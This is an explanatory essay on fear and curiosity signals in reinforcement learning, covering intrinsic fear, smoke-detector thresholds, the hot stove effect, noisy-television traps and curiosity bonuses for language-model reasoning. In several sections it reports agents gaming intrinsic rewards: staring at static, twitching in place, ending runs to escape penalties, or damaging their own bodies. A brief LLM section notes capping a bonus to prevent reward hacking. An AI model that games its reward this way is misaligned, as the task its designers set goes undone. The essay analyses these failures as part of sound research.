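Fear penalises an agent for getting close to harm. A pain signal starts only at contact, which is too late for dangers such as being hit by a truck.

The word "fear" covers two mechanisms. One is an innate alarm that responds to a fixed cue, such as a steep drop, a rapidly growing shape, or extreme heat. The other is a learned prediction of harm. A person can fear a cliff edge without ever having fallen, but comes to fear a particular road junction only after a near miss or a warning.

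LeCun assigns the alarm to a hardwired cost and the prediction to a critic. But in a passage that Byrnes quotes, he says the hardwired cost can also evaluate future situations forecast by the agent's model of the world. A robot with a fixed penalty for extreme heat could then reject a plan that leads through a fire it can't yet feel. Whether the penalty comes in time depends on a forecast that the robot had to learn to make.

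### Harms that come only once

An agent has to fear some harms before it first encounters them. A robot that drives off a roof, for example, is destroyed before it can use the lesson. Even a simulated robot that can start again may learn nothing if the fall simply ends the run, because the reward signal is the same as if time had run out. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, call this kind of ending a "non-descriptive terminal condition". They mention poisonous plants and fast highways, which give no gradual sign of danger as an agent approaches.

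Evolution can protect animals from such harms because those without the right fear die and the survivors pass theirs on. Social animals can also learn a fear from a parent or companion. A designer can copy either solution by hardwiring a cue or by giving the agent examples of danger from outside its own experience. Hardwiring works well for heat, which the agent can detect by temperature, but no cue that simple identifies a fast road.

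### Learning to fear the steps before a catastrophe

A separate fear signal may be useful even though a value function already spreads a penalty back to the steps that led to it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that the neural network in a DQN can forget the penalty.

In the simplest test, a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right in steps of 0.01, with some random error. The reward at each step equals the position, so it is highest at the top of the hill, on the right, but going past either end is fatal. A DQN soon learns to turn back before the edge. Once it stops falling, its training data contain fewer and fewer falls, and the network loses what it learned from them. The player drifts towards always moving right and falls again. A larger penalty for falling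 doesn't help, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the falls.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, works as follows:

1. The designer specifies which events count as catastrophes, such as falling off the hill.
2. When a catastrophe happens, the program stores the last few states before it in a danger collection. The number of states is the fear radius. Earlier states from the same run go into a safe collection.
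3. A second network, the fear model, trains on equal numbers of states from the two collections. It learns to output 1 for danger and 0 for safety.
4. The program subtracts the fear model's output, multiplied by a weight λ, from the target used to train the value estimates.

The target for an action that earns r and leads to situation s′ is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where F is the fear model and max Q is the value of the best next action. (Lipton and colleagues print this line without γ.) The danger collection never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.

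Suppose the player is at 0.96, γ is 0.9, and the value network's estimates no longer reflect the danger at the edge. The network predicts a reward of 0.97 per step forever after a move to the right, worth 9.7 in total, and 0.95 per step after a move to the left, worth 9.5. Without fear, the targets are 0.96 + 0.9 × 9.7 = 9.69 for right and 0.96 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9.51 for left, so the agent learns to go right. If the fear model outputs 0.5 at 0.97 and 0.1 at 0.95, and λ is 40, as it was in this test, the targets become −10.31 for right and 5.51 for left, so the agent learns to go left. Any λ above 0.45 would have reversed this choice.

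With intrinsic fear, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs, while the ordinary DQN kept falling from time to time. Training the DQN more often on its past catastrophes did not work as a substitute.

The fear radius also mattered in a second test, balancing a pole on a moving cart. With a short radius, some agents kept failing because the fear model responded only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues then used a radius of 20. In successful runs, the model often gave outputs between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a gradual warning.

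They also tested the fear penalty on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. It raised the score in all three. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, but the DQN with the penalty learned to cross. In Seaquest, agents with the penalty scored more but died about as often as those without it, so a fear penalty can improve performance without making an agent safer.

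Unlike potential-based shaping, intrinsic fear can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy without fear spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, then adding fear lowers average reward by at most λε, where λ is the weight on the fear penalty. With ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step for a weight of 0.5, but it could be as high as 0.4 for a weight of 40.

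### Fear learned from other people's reactions and examples

Intrinsic fear needs catastrophes to learn from, but human physiology can provide an earlier warning. When a driver is startled or anxious, less blood flows to the skin, and the pulse in a fingertip weakens. For *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) recorded this signal from four licensed drivers as each steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes. They then trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view ahead. The predicted strength fell as the car approached obstacles, whether or not it hit them.

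They trained a self-driving car in the same simulator with the reward

w × task reward + (1 − w) × predicted pulse strength

where the task was to drive fast, travel far or reach a goal. Averaged over ten runs, a mixture with w around 0.25 learned better than the task reward alone. With too little weight on the task, the car stayed safe by hardly moving.

To test whether the network was only measuring the distance to the wall, McDuff and Kapoor replaced its output with a formula based on the exact distance, and the car did worse. Their main results used the network trained on the driver whose pulse was hardest to predict, with an error of 0.19 compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for the other three. Networks trained on the other drivers gave similar results, so the benefit doesn't seem to require a very accurate model of a person's fear.

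In another version, fear supplied all of the reward in the first episode, half in the second, a third in the third, and so on. The car avoided crashes for longer than with a constant mixture. This makes sense if fear is most useful while the agent knows least about driving.

Sanchez and colleagues used examples instead of bodily signals. Their simulated agent had to follow a sidewalk to a goal, and stepping into the street ended the run without a penalty. They gave a memory network 38 short image sequences of walking into danger and 38 of walking elsewhere. The agent then received a penalty whenever its last three views resembled the dangerous examples closely enough.

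At the two more sensitive settings, agents lasted an average of 129 and 135 steps out of a possible 150, compared with 115 without fear. At the least sensitive setting, they lasted 108. The agents learned something about what to avoid from 38 examples, but none of them learned the task. Their average task reward was at most 0.001, while a method that started from a known good policy earned 0.769.

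An older version that compared single images did much worse, lasting only 61 steps. It penalized the agent constantly, by about 0.49 per step on average, and the surest way to stop the penalty was to end the run. McDuff and Kapoor's car had the opposite incentive, because it received a positive reward for calm and so gained by prolonging the run.

### Driving agents that forecast danger

Later driving agents use a learned model to forecast danger. One of them, FNI-RL, counts both expected harm and uncertainty as fear. NTU (2024), the Singapore university whose researchers helped develop it, reports that the agent avoided collisions better than human drivers when another vehicle suddenly cut into its lane.

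Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, describe a more recent system called SAGE. Several neural networks predict what will happen next, and the system calculates

fear = β × predicted chance of a safety violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty

Uncertainty raises the agent's fear, as the chance of a violation does. With β at 0.5, fear is 0.35 on a familiar road with a 70% chance of a violation and no uncertainty, and also on an unfamiliar road with a 10% chance and an uncertainty of 0.6.

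In SAGE, fear lowers the value of actions during learning. When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert briefly takes control, and the agent learns from what the expert did. The threshold drops when the agent's recent predictions have been poor, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar conditions.

Hu and colleagues tested it on traffic recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company, and on altered versions in which other vehicles behaved more dangerously. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no fear component.

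| Agent | Collisions in recorded traffic | Collisions in dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

*Results on 100 scenarios not used in training, averaged over five training runs.*

SAGE drove about 5% slower than SAC in dangerous traffic, which is too little to explain the result. The expert's help during training may explain more of it, since SAC had none. A test on a small wheeled robot gives a fairer comparison because it included HG-DAgger, which also learns from expert interventions. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials, HG-DAgger in 70 and SAC in 47.

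### Penalties and hard limits

A fear penalty leaves the agent free to accept danger if the reward is high enough. To limit this, Hu and colleagues set a target for average fear. Their program raises the weight on fear when the agent exceeds the target and lowers it otherwise. However, an agent can meet the target and still feel strong fear on some steps. If the target is 0.1, for example, the agent can feel no fear on 90 of 100 steps and the maximum of 1 on the other ten.

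They also choose a penalty for actual violations that is large enough to outweigh any reward the agent could earn beforehand. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and a reckless course leads to a crash within 20 steps. The agent can earn at most 18.2 in discounted reward before the crash, and discounting leaves at least 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of the penalty. A penalty above 22.3 therefore makes the reckless course worse than the least rewarding safe one. (Their formula adds a small allowance for fear itself.) This guarantee only covers a choice between a certain crash and certain safety, so the agent can still accept a small chance of a crash in return for more reward.

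A hard constraint removes the choice by replacing any action that breaks a rule. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, combine the two approaches in a simulated car. In ordinary traffic, one policy learns with a penalty for forecast danger. In an emergency, a second policy takes over, and the program corrects its actions. For each threatening vehicle, it calculates the braking needed to keep a minimum gap:

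braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × (distance − minimum gap))

If the car is closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 25 metres away, and the minimum gap is 5 metres, the car needs at least 2.5 metres per second squared of braking. The program increases any gentler braking to 2.5 and leaves harder braking unchanged.

At a fairly busy junction, the emergency policy alone crossed without a collision in 93.3% of runs, but in only 82.0% when its limits were removed. Removing the fear penalty from the ordinary policy reduced its success rate from 97.3% to 93.6%. Together, the two policies succeeded in 97.6% of runs, which is hardly better than the ordinary policy alone, but they crossed in 22.3 seconds instead of 29.8.

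At the busiest simulated junction, the combined system had the highest success rate of the 15 methods (97.1%, compared with 93.5% for FNI-RL), but 12 of the others typically left more time before a potential collision.

A hard limit can be impossible to satisfy. If the same car is closing at 20 metres per second on a vehicle 10 metres away, the formula gives a required deceleration of 40 metres per second squared, several times what ordinary brakes can achieve, so the agent has no permitted action left. A constraint works best when something else, such as a fear penalty, has already kept the agent out of situations like this.

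### When false alarms are worth having

Both penalties and limits depend on deciding how much evidence of danger is enough. The evolutionary physician Randolph Nesse argues that a good alarm should often go off for nothing. In Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. If fleeing gives complete protection, it should flee whenever

p > cost of fleeing / cost of an attack

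where p is the probability that the lion is there. If fleeing costs 100 calories and an attack costs 10,000, the animal should flee at anything above a 1% chance.

Suppose an animal hears 100 noises, each with a 5% chance of being a lion. Fleeing every time uses 10,000 calories. If the animal ignores them all, it suffers five attacks on average and loses 50,000 calories. Fleeing therefore saves an average of 40,000 calories, even though about 95 of the 100 escapes are unnecessary. Nesse's figure of 99% false alarms applies to noises right at the 1% threshold. For louder or closer noises, a smaller share of alarms would be false.

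The threshold for responding rises if the response is less effective or does more harm. If fleeing works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%. A car that brakes hard for every shadow may cause a collision behind it, so its threshold should be higher than if braking only caused a short delay. In both cases, better information reduces false alarms without reducing safety.

Lipton and colleagues' fear model is prone to false alarms because it is trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, although dangerous ones are rare in practice. If one state in 100 is dangerous, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of only about 1%. These false alarms would suit Nesse's animal, but a designer who read the output as a 50% chance of catastrophe would misjudge how much weight to give the fear penalty.

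The penalty also applies at every step, even if only one accident is possible. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 10 and requires 50 steps through a narrow corridor where the fear model outputs 0.02 at each step. Ignoring discounting, the penalties add up to 5 with a weight of 5, so the robot makes the delivery. With a weight of 40 they add up to 40, and the robot stays where it is.

### Places an agent stops visiting

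Nesse's formula leaves out another drawback of false alarms, which is that an animal that runs away doesn't find out whether the lion was there. Denrell (2024) analyses this problem, known as the hot stove effect, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Learners keep trying things they overestimate and discover the mistake, but they avoid things they underestimate, so those mistakes persist.

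For example, 100 robots each cross a bridge that is slippery one day in ten. Ten slip the first time and never return, so they keep estimating the risk at 100%. If the other 90 keep crossing until they know the true risk, the average estimate is 19%, almost twice the true 10%. Denrell proves that the bias remains even if learners visit places they think are bad less often, rather than never, and that most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability have it too.

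Intrinsic fear could make such mistakes especially persistent. If a robot crashes in a doorway because of a loose mat, the states just before the crash stay in the danger collection permanently. Even if someone removes the mat, a robot that avoids the doorway collects no examples of passing through it safely.

Learning more cleverly doesn't completely solve this. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) works out the best possible strategy for an animal that has to learn which cues mean danger. Some individuals using this strategy still became too cautious after bad luck and stayed that way, because checking whether a cue was harmless had a downside. *The road not taken* suggests that choices about whether to check could help explain why people with similar experiences differ in anxiety, although no one has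 yet repeated its experiments with frightening stimuli.

SAGE partly avoids this problem because an expert takes the agent through situations it fears, and the agent learns from the result. An agent without an expert needs some other reason to enter situations where its predictions are poor, because fear alone discourages it from doing so, particularly if uncertainty itself counts as danger.

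## Curiosity as a reward for novelty and surprise

Curiosity gives an agent a reason to go where fear would keep it from going. The usual method is to add a bonus for novelty or surprise to the task reward:

r = task reward + β × bonus

The weight β sets how much the bonus counts. It matters most when task rewards are rare, as in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To earn the first points, a player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, dodge an enemy and climb up to a key. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a DQN that explored by occasionally acting at random scored 0 after 200 million frames.

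### Four formulas and three rooms

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, compares the main ways to calculate the bonus:

- Visit count: 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in this situation. The agent earns more for rare situations.
- Prediction error: the squared difference between what the agent predicted and what happened. This rewards surprise.
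- Learning progress: the prediction error before the agent learns from an observation, minus its error on the same observation afterwards. Here the agent earns a reward for getting better at predicting.
- Information gain: the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's new beliefs and its old ones, which measures how far an observation has moved them.

Suppose a robot can look into three rooms, each with a lamp that is either on or off. In the learnable room the lamp is always on, but the robot has never been there. In the mastered room the lamp is always on, and the robot has seen it 98 times. In the noise room a coin toss sets the lamp before each visit, and the robot has found it on in 49 of 98 visits. If a lamp was on in k of n visits, the robot estimates its chance of being on as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is one half before the first visit. The robot now looks into each room once and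 finds all three lamps on.

| Bonus | Learnable room | Mastered room | Noise room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Learning progress | 0.139 | 0.000002 | 0.005 |
| Information gain | 0.193 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

*Illustration. Information gain is in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.*

Prediction error gives the same reward in the learnable room and the noise room. Learning progress and information gain give a clearly higher reward in the learnable room, but they still give a small reward in the noise room because the robot is refining its estimate of the coin.

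On a first visit, all four formulas would have given the noise room the same reward as the learnable room, so the first reward can't be used to identify noise. The formulas differ in how soon the reward runs out. With prediction error, the robot can collect at most about 0.64 in total from the learnable room, however often it returns. It collects about 0.25 on every visit to the noise room, so its total there passes 0.64 on the third visit.

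Visit counts work here only because the robot counts rooms. If it counted pictures instead, and the noise room had 20 flickering lamps, the lamps could form more than a million patterns and the robot would count almost every picture as new.

The reward for information gain also depends on what the information is about. In the table, it is about a fixed fact, the lamp's long-run chance of being on. An agent rewarded instead for learning the current state of the world could throw a fair die forever, and Belikov calculates that it would earn ln 6, or about 1.79 nats, on every throw.

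### From Schmidhuber to Montezuma's Revenge

*Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first computational version of such a drive, in 1991. Schmidhuber also proposed rewarding an agent only for things that are hard to predict but learnable, which would exclude the noise room.

Novelty and surprise are harder to measure when an agent's input is images. An image almost never repeats exactly, so the agent can't just count its visits to a place, and predicting every pixel is difficult even in a familiar place. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested a prediction-error bonus on 14 Atari games and found that agents learned significantly faster than with random exploration. In one game, the agent learned to surface its vessel at the right time partly because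 its model predicted the effects of surfacing badly, which earned the agent a large bonus.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) describes a way to estimate how often an agent has seen a screen, even if the exact image never repeats. A program estimates the screen's probability given the screens so far, then measures how much that probability rises after it sees the screen once more. A large rise means the screen was unfamiliar. If the probability rises by a quarter, for example, the program treats the screen as if the agent had seen it 1/0.25 = 4 times and gives the agent a bonus of 1/√4 = 0.5. On five hard Atari games, the largest improvements came in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture.

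Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, returned to prediction error but changed what the agent had to predict. One network turns each image into a short list of numbers, called features, and learns to work out from the features of two successive images which action the agent took between them. Another network predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The bonus is

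(η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where η is a scaling factor. The features only have to reveal the agent's action, so the first network has no reason to record leaves moving in the wind.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room version of the shooting game Doom, where the agent's only reward from the game was 1 for finding a vest. From the farthest room, the best route took about 350 steps. They report that the curiosity bonus was crucial for learning the task. In Super Mario Bros, an agent whose only reward was curiosity crossed a significant part of the first level, and what it learned there helped it explore later levels faster.

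In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues also removed the game score and trained agents on prediction error alone, in a range of simulated environments including Atari games. Burda and others then introduced random network distillation. A network with fixed random weights converts each image into numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network's error is the bonus, which is small for images that resemble earlier ones. The bonus gives roughly the same information as a visit count, without a model of what happens next.

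### The noisy television

The best-known failure of these bonuses involves a television that shows random static. Pathak and colleagues credit the example to Schmidhuber.

Suppose a robot whose reward is its prediction error finds such a television in one room of a house. At first everything in the house is surprising, so the television doesn't stand out. As the robot explores, it gets better at predicting the other rooms and receives less reward there, while its error on the static stays the same. Because the television remains a dependable source of reward, the robot's value function comes to assign high value to it and to the corridor leading to it. If the static gives a reward of 0.25 per step and γ is 0.99, staying in front of it forever is worth 25, whereas the learnable room in the earlier example was worth at most 0.64. The robot therefore stays at the television and stops visiting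 the places where it could have learned something.

The features that Pathak and colleagues use remove static that the robot can't influence, but probably not a television that switches to a random channel when the robot presses a button on the remote control. The network has to detect that the picture changed to tell whether the robot pressed the button, so it has to record something about each picture, and the robot can't predict which picture comes next. The features may also leave out too much. Pathak and colleagues want them to cover things that can affect the agent, such as another vehicle, but a robot can work out which way it turned its wheels without seeing an approaching truck.

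In random network distillation, the prediction target depends only on the picture already on the screen, so the agent doesn't have to predict the next one. An agent watching a television that flips between ten pictures soon stops earning a bonus. It could earn one for much longer by watching pure static, because no frame repeats.

Other fixes estimate learning progress or information gain. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, Hadi's write-up of an April 2026 seminar, describes two approximations that now run on ordinary hardware. One rewards changes in prediction error between the agent's current model and a slowly updated average of its earlier versions. The other trains several models and rewards disagreement between their predictions. In the noise room, all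 the models eventually predict a 50% chance that the lamp is on, so their predictions match and the reward disappears.

An agent can also get stuck when there is no television. Hadi describes a simulated swimmer that received a bonus for prediction error. It twitched its joints in place and never approached a nearby ball. The twitching was hard enough to predict that the swimmer kept earning the bonus.

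### A comparison on equal terms

By 2019 several research groups had reported record scores in Montezuma's Revenge, but they had used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed these differences by adding each exploration bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, and training it for 200 million frames. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and used the same settings in nine other games.

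In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points, while random exploration did poorly. The 2016 counting method reached about 5,000 points and did at least as well as the newer bonuses.

The advantage mostly disappeared in other games. In the other five games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, agents with a bonus did about as well as agents that sometimes acted at random, and all of them scored far below people. In Gravitar, random exploration did clearly better than the other methods. In four easier games, the counting bonus lowered the score in all but Seaquest, while random network distillation and the bonus from Pathak and colleagues only matched random exploration.

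Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that earlier progress on the hard games may have come from better learning algorithms rather than from the bonuses. Researchers had called those games hard because a plain DQN couldn't learn them, and Rainbow is better than DQN at identifying which past actions led to a reward.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the newer methods. Ali Taïga and colleagues left out other techniques that were critical to the original results with random network distillation, and some researchers train their agents ten times longer. Tuning on one game may also have produced bonus weights that were too large for easy games, where a bonus mainly distracts the agent from scoring. But designers face this problem in practice, because they have to set β before they know how much exploration a task will need.

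### Losing track of the frontier

A bonus can also run out before the agent has finished exploring. Suppose a robot starts at a junction between two long corridors. It explores half of the left one, and then its next run happens to take it to the right. By the time it finishes the right corridor, it has used up the bonus near the entrance to the left one, so no reward leads it back to the half it hasn't seen. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem detachment.

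A robot that remembers the way back to a place will still have difficulty returning there if it continues to explore as it goes. If it acts randomly on 5% of steps, it has less than a 1% chance of completing a 100-step route without taking any random actions.

Ecoffet and colleagues designed the Go-Explore family of algorithms in response. The agent first returns directly to a promising place at the edge of the area it has visited, and only then explores.

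Ady, Shariff and colleagues identify a more basic weakness in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022). An agent receives a novelty bonus only after it has seen something, when the thing is no longer new. The bonus therefore draws the agent back to places that were recently new, and the agent must find unknown places from there by chance. Most bonuses also fade permanently, so an agent has no reason to check whether a familiar place has changed. An early exception was Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ (1990), which used a bonus that grew with the time since the agent's last visit.

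### What a curious reader does

People often feel what psychologists call specific curiosity, the desire to know one particular thing. Ady and colleagues give the example of a detective story in which a character notices a splash of dark fluid on a wall. A reader becomes curious on that page but has to read on to find out how the fluid got there. A program rewarded for surprise would earn its bonus on the page with the splash, so it would have an incentive to reread that page.

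Ady and colleagues list five properties of specific curiosity:

| Property | A curious reader | A typical bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Directed at a known unknown | Turns the page to learn about the splash | Rewards a surprising page after the agent has read it |
| Ends when satisfied | Doesn't reread the answer | Shrinks gradually over repeated visits |
| Voluntary exposure | Buys mysteries in order to become curious | Shrinks with each trip to the bookshop, though new books arrive |
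| Transient | Forgets a magazine headline after leaving the shop | Remains until the agent collects it |
| Builds on earlier knowledge | Prefers questions related to existing interests | Treats equally unfamiliar things alike |

*Illustration: the examples in the last column follow from the formulas above.*

The psychological evidence is stronger for some of these properties than for others. A trivia question beside a lift, with a note that the answer was in the stairwell, increased the number of people who took the stairs. In another experiment, people who failed to solve a puzzle were more willing to work for the solution immediately than 24 hours later, which supports the idea that curiosity is transient. Ady and colleagues say that very few experiments have directly tested whether curiosity ends when satisfied. In one that did, people who saw only a blurred picture reported more curiosity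 than people who saw the blurred picture and then the clear version.

They also built a simple agent with three of the properties. In a small grid world, it headed directly for whatever would satisfy its curiosity, and over time it came to prefer the place where it tended to become curious. But hand-written rules determined when the agent became curious and what about, so it didn't have to recognise gaps in its own knowledge, which is the hardest part of specific curiosity.

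### A curiosity reward tested against a fish

Researchers can also judge a curiosity reward by whether it makes a simulated animal behave like a real one. Reece Keller of Carnegie Mellon University did this with larval zebrafish, whose transparent heads let researchers record activity across the whole brain. In the experiment Hadi describes, the fish's head is held still while a striped floor drifts beneath it in virtual reality. Normally the floor's motion responds to the fish's tail movements. When the experimenters turn off this response, the fish swims, gets nowhere, gives up for a while and then tries again.

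Keller's simulated fish first swims freely and learns how its body and the water behave. This model then stays fixed, as a stand-in for what evolution or early life has taught a real fish. In the experiment, the simulated fish measures how far its new surroundings depart from the fixed model, and its reward is

|current mismatch − recent average mismatch|

Suppose swimming without effect gives a mismatch of 5 and resting gives a mismatch of 1. After a long period of swimming, the recent average is 5 and the reward is zero. If the fish rests, the reward jumps to 4 and then falls as the average drops towards 1. If the fish then starts swimming again, the reward jumps back to 4. The reward therefore favours switching between swimming and resting.

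The simulated fish alternated between short bursts of swimming and longer rests, as real fish do. Agents with five other rewards, including prediction error, disagreement between models, learning progress and random network distillation, either swam at full power throughout or stopped moving.

Keller also matched each real neuron in the fish's brain to the single unit in the artificial network whose activity was most similar. The match was as close as the match between two fish, although Keller had not trained the network on brain recordings.

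The brain result is weaker evidence than it sounds because two underlying patterns account for nearly all the brain activity in this experiment, so many programs could reproduce it. The prediction-error agent accounted for about 60% of the variation in neural activity even though it behaved nothing like a fish. The behaviour is more informative, but a reward for changes in mismatch was always likely to produce switching. A better test would use the reward unchanged to predict what fish do in a different experiment.

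### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Developers who train a language model to reason often reward it only for a correct final answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) compares this to sparse rewards in games, since the model has to find a long chain of correct steps before it gets a reward to learn from. The paper lists curiosity bonuses as one of five strategies for exploring possible solutions.

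Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to count how often a model had used each kind of reasoning. They converted each solution into a list of numbers and sorted similar lists into the same cell, but most solutions landed in a few neighbouring cells, so the counts said little about novelty. They then rewarded the model for solutions that it considered improbable itself:

bonus = −(1/T) × Σ log(probability of each token)

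where T is the number of tokens, the pieces of text that the model writes one at a time. To prevent reward hacking, they capped the bonus at a fraction of the reward for the answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and the cap is one third, a correct answer can earn at most 1.33 and a wrong one at most −0.67. An odd but wrong answer therefore never beats a correct one.

A useful side effect of the bonus is that a wrong answer scores worst when the model was sure of it, because it then gets the smallest bonus. Ordinary training made the model equally confident in its right and wrong answers, but with the bonus it remained more confident in the right ones.

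Dai and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The result depended on when they reduced the bonus.

| Bonus during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Reduced steadily | 48.7 |
| Reduced along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Strong at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6 |

The gain of 2.4 points is modest. On the 30 problems of one 2024 competition, the average score rose from 20.8% to 23.3%, which is less than one extra problem solved. The gain comes from the best of four schedules compared on the same tests, so a new test would probably show a slightly smaller one. A second bonus, based on disagreement between several value estimates, raised the average from 46.5 to as much as 48.6 with a different training algorithm.

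Other designs also have safeguards against meaningless novelty. *Count Counts* (2025) ignores code that a model writes for mathematics problems that don't call for it, and discards isolated spikes in the bonus. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards improbable reasoning steps but adds a penalty so that a few very rare words can't dominate the reward. *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by the distance between numerical summaries of solutions. Dai and colleagues found such summaries too coarse for counting, although distances between them may preserve differences that sorting them into cells loses.

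### Combining rewards that fail in different ways

Each kind of bonus can fail in its own way, so a designer might combine several in the hope that the failures cancel out. Belikov examines this possibility in a research agenda from September 2026.

Empowerment is a reward that measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. An agent in an open square with four free directions can reliably bring about four different outcomes, so it has 2 bits of empowerment. Television static adds no empowerment because the agent can't control it. But an agent seeking empowerment may play endlessly with a switch that has many settings, a failure that Belikov calls "camping on a toy". A reward for prediction error avoids this failure because it stops rewarding the agent for playing with the switch once the agent can predict what the switch does, but it keeps rewarding the agent for watching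 static, which stays unpredictable.

Adding these two rewards would not remove either trap. The agent would still get a reward for prediction error from the static and a reward for empowerment from the switch, so it would stay at whichever gave more. Multiplying the rewards might work better, because each trap scores close to zero on one of them.

Adding a bonus to another reward can help in other cases. Belikov describes an agent rewarded for having distinct skills, meaning skills that an observer could tell apart by where they take the agent. In an open circle, the agent can earn this reward by moving a tiny distance from the centre in a different direction for each skill. A bonus for distance from earlier positions encourages it to go further, which it can do without making its skills less distinct.

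Belikov doubts that any choice of reward will completely solve the problem, and proposes changing the environment as well. People enjoy video games but eventually have to stop and eat. In the proposed experiment, simulated predators have limited energy, and their movements become weaker and less accurate as it runs down. Finding food earns no direct reward, but a hungry agent loses control over its surroundings and therefore loses empowerment. Tests with a toy, a noisy television and prey that tries to escape would show whether this is enough to keep agents moving. Belikov has not yet run these experiments.

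The plan would work less well for an agent rewarded for prediction error. Such an agent might find hunger rewarding, because hunger makes its movements weak and erratic, and therefore harder to predict.

### Whether curiosity should fade

Baldassarre points out that hunger returns after every meal, whereas curiosity about a particular fact normally disappears for good once the agent has learned it. An agent could therefore have a childhood driven mainly by curiosity, followed by an adulthood devoted to its task. The REAL robotics competition uses this arrangement. A simulated arm first plays with objects without any goal, and the organisers then test it on tasks it has not seen.

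The case for fading out the bonus is strongest when the task stays the same. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias the final policy away from the best one, because the agent is still rewarded for something other than the task. The results with language models fit this, since a constant bonus brought no gain.

Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, take almost the opposite view. They suggest that variety is the lifelong objective of animals, and that food and water are only means to it. They cite experiments in which monkeys gave up rewards for information that brought no reward, and rats preferred exploring a maze to staying in a cage with free food. In their main example, an agent maximises

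Σ γᵗ × [H(actions) + α × H(next situations)]

where H is entropy, a measure of how varied or unpredictable something is, and α is a weight. An agent that chooses evenly among four actions earns 2 bits per step from the first term. With a dead battery, it can only stay still and earns nothing. With γ at 0.99, avoiding that outcome is worth up to 200 bits, so the agent learns to recharge without any separate reward for doing so.

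If α is positive, the second term rewards unpredictable events for their own sake, so the noisy television problem returns. Such an agent also has no reason to do a job. To criticise ordinary rewards, Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a dishwashing robot whose designer gave it extra reward for delicate glassware, and who then moves it to a student canteen that has none. A robot that valued only variety would adapt to the canteen but might never wash the dishes.

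These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the bonus for any particular thing can fade while the drive to find new things remains. A designer can remove the drive if the agent's world is fixed and the agent has learned it. A household robot that will encounter new rooms, tools and people for ten years needs some curiosity throughout, weighted low enough that its work still comes first.

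### Curiosity without pain

Gwern argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that curiosity would work badly in an agent that didn't feel pain as painful, because few states are as novel or as hard to predict as those an agent can reach by injuring itself.

The fixes for the noisy television don't stop a curiosity reward from favoring injury. A good curiosity reward can exclude static because the agent can't control it or learn to predict it. But the agent can injure itself, and a damaged body moves according to new rules that the agent can learn, so damage scores well on learning progress and information gain as well as on prediction error.

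Suppose a robot bends its wrist out of shape and has to relearn how its arm moves, earning a reward of 0.1 for learning progress at each of the next 200 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the total discounted reward is about 8.7. If the robot has already learned everything else within reach, damaging its wrist is its best option unless the penalty for damage is larger than 8.7.

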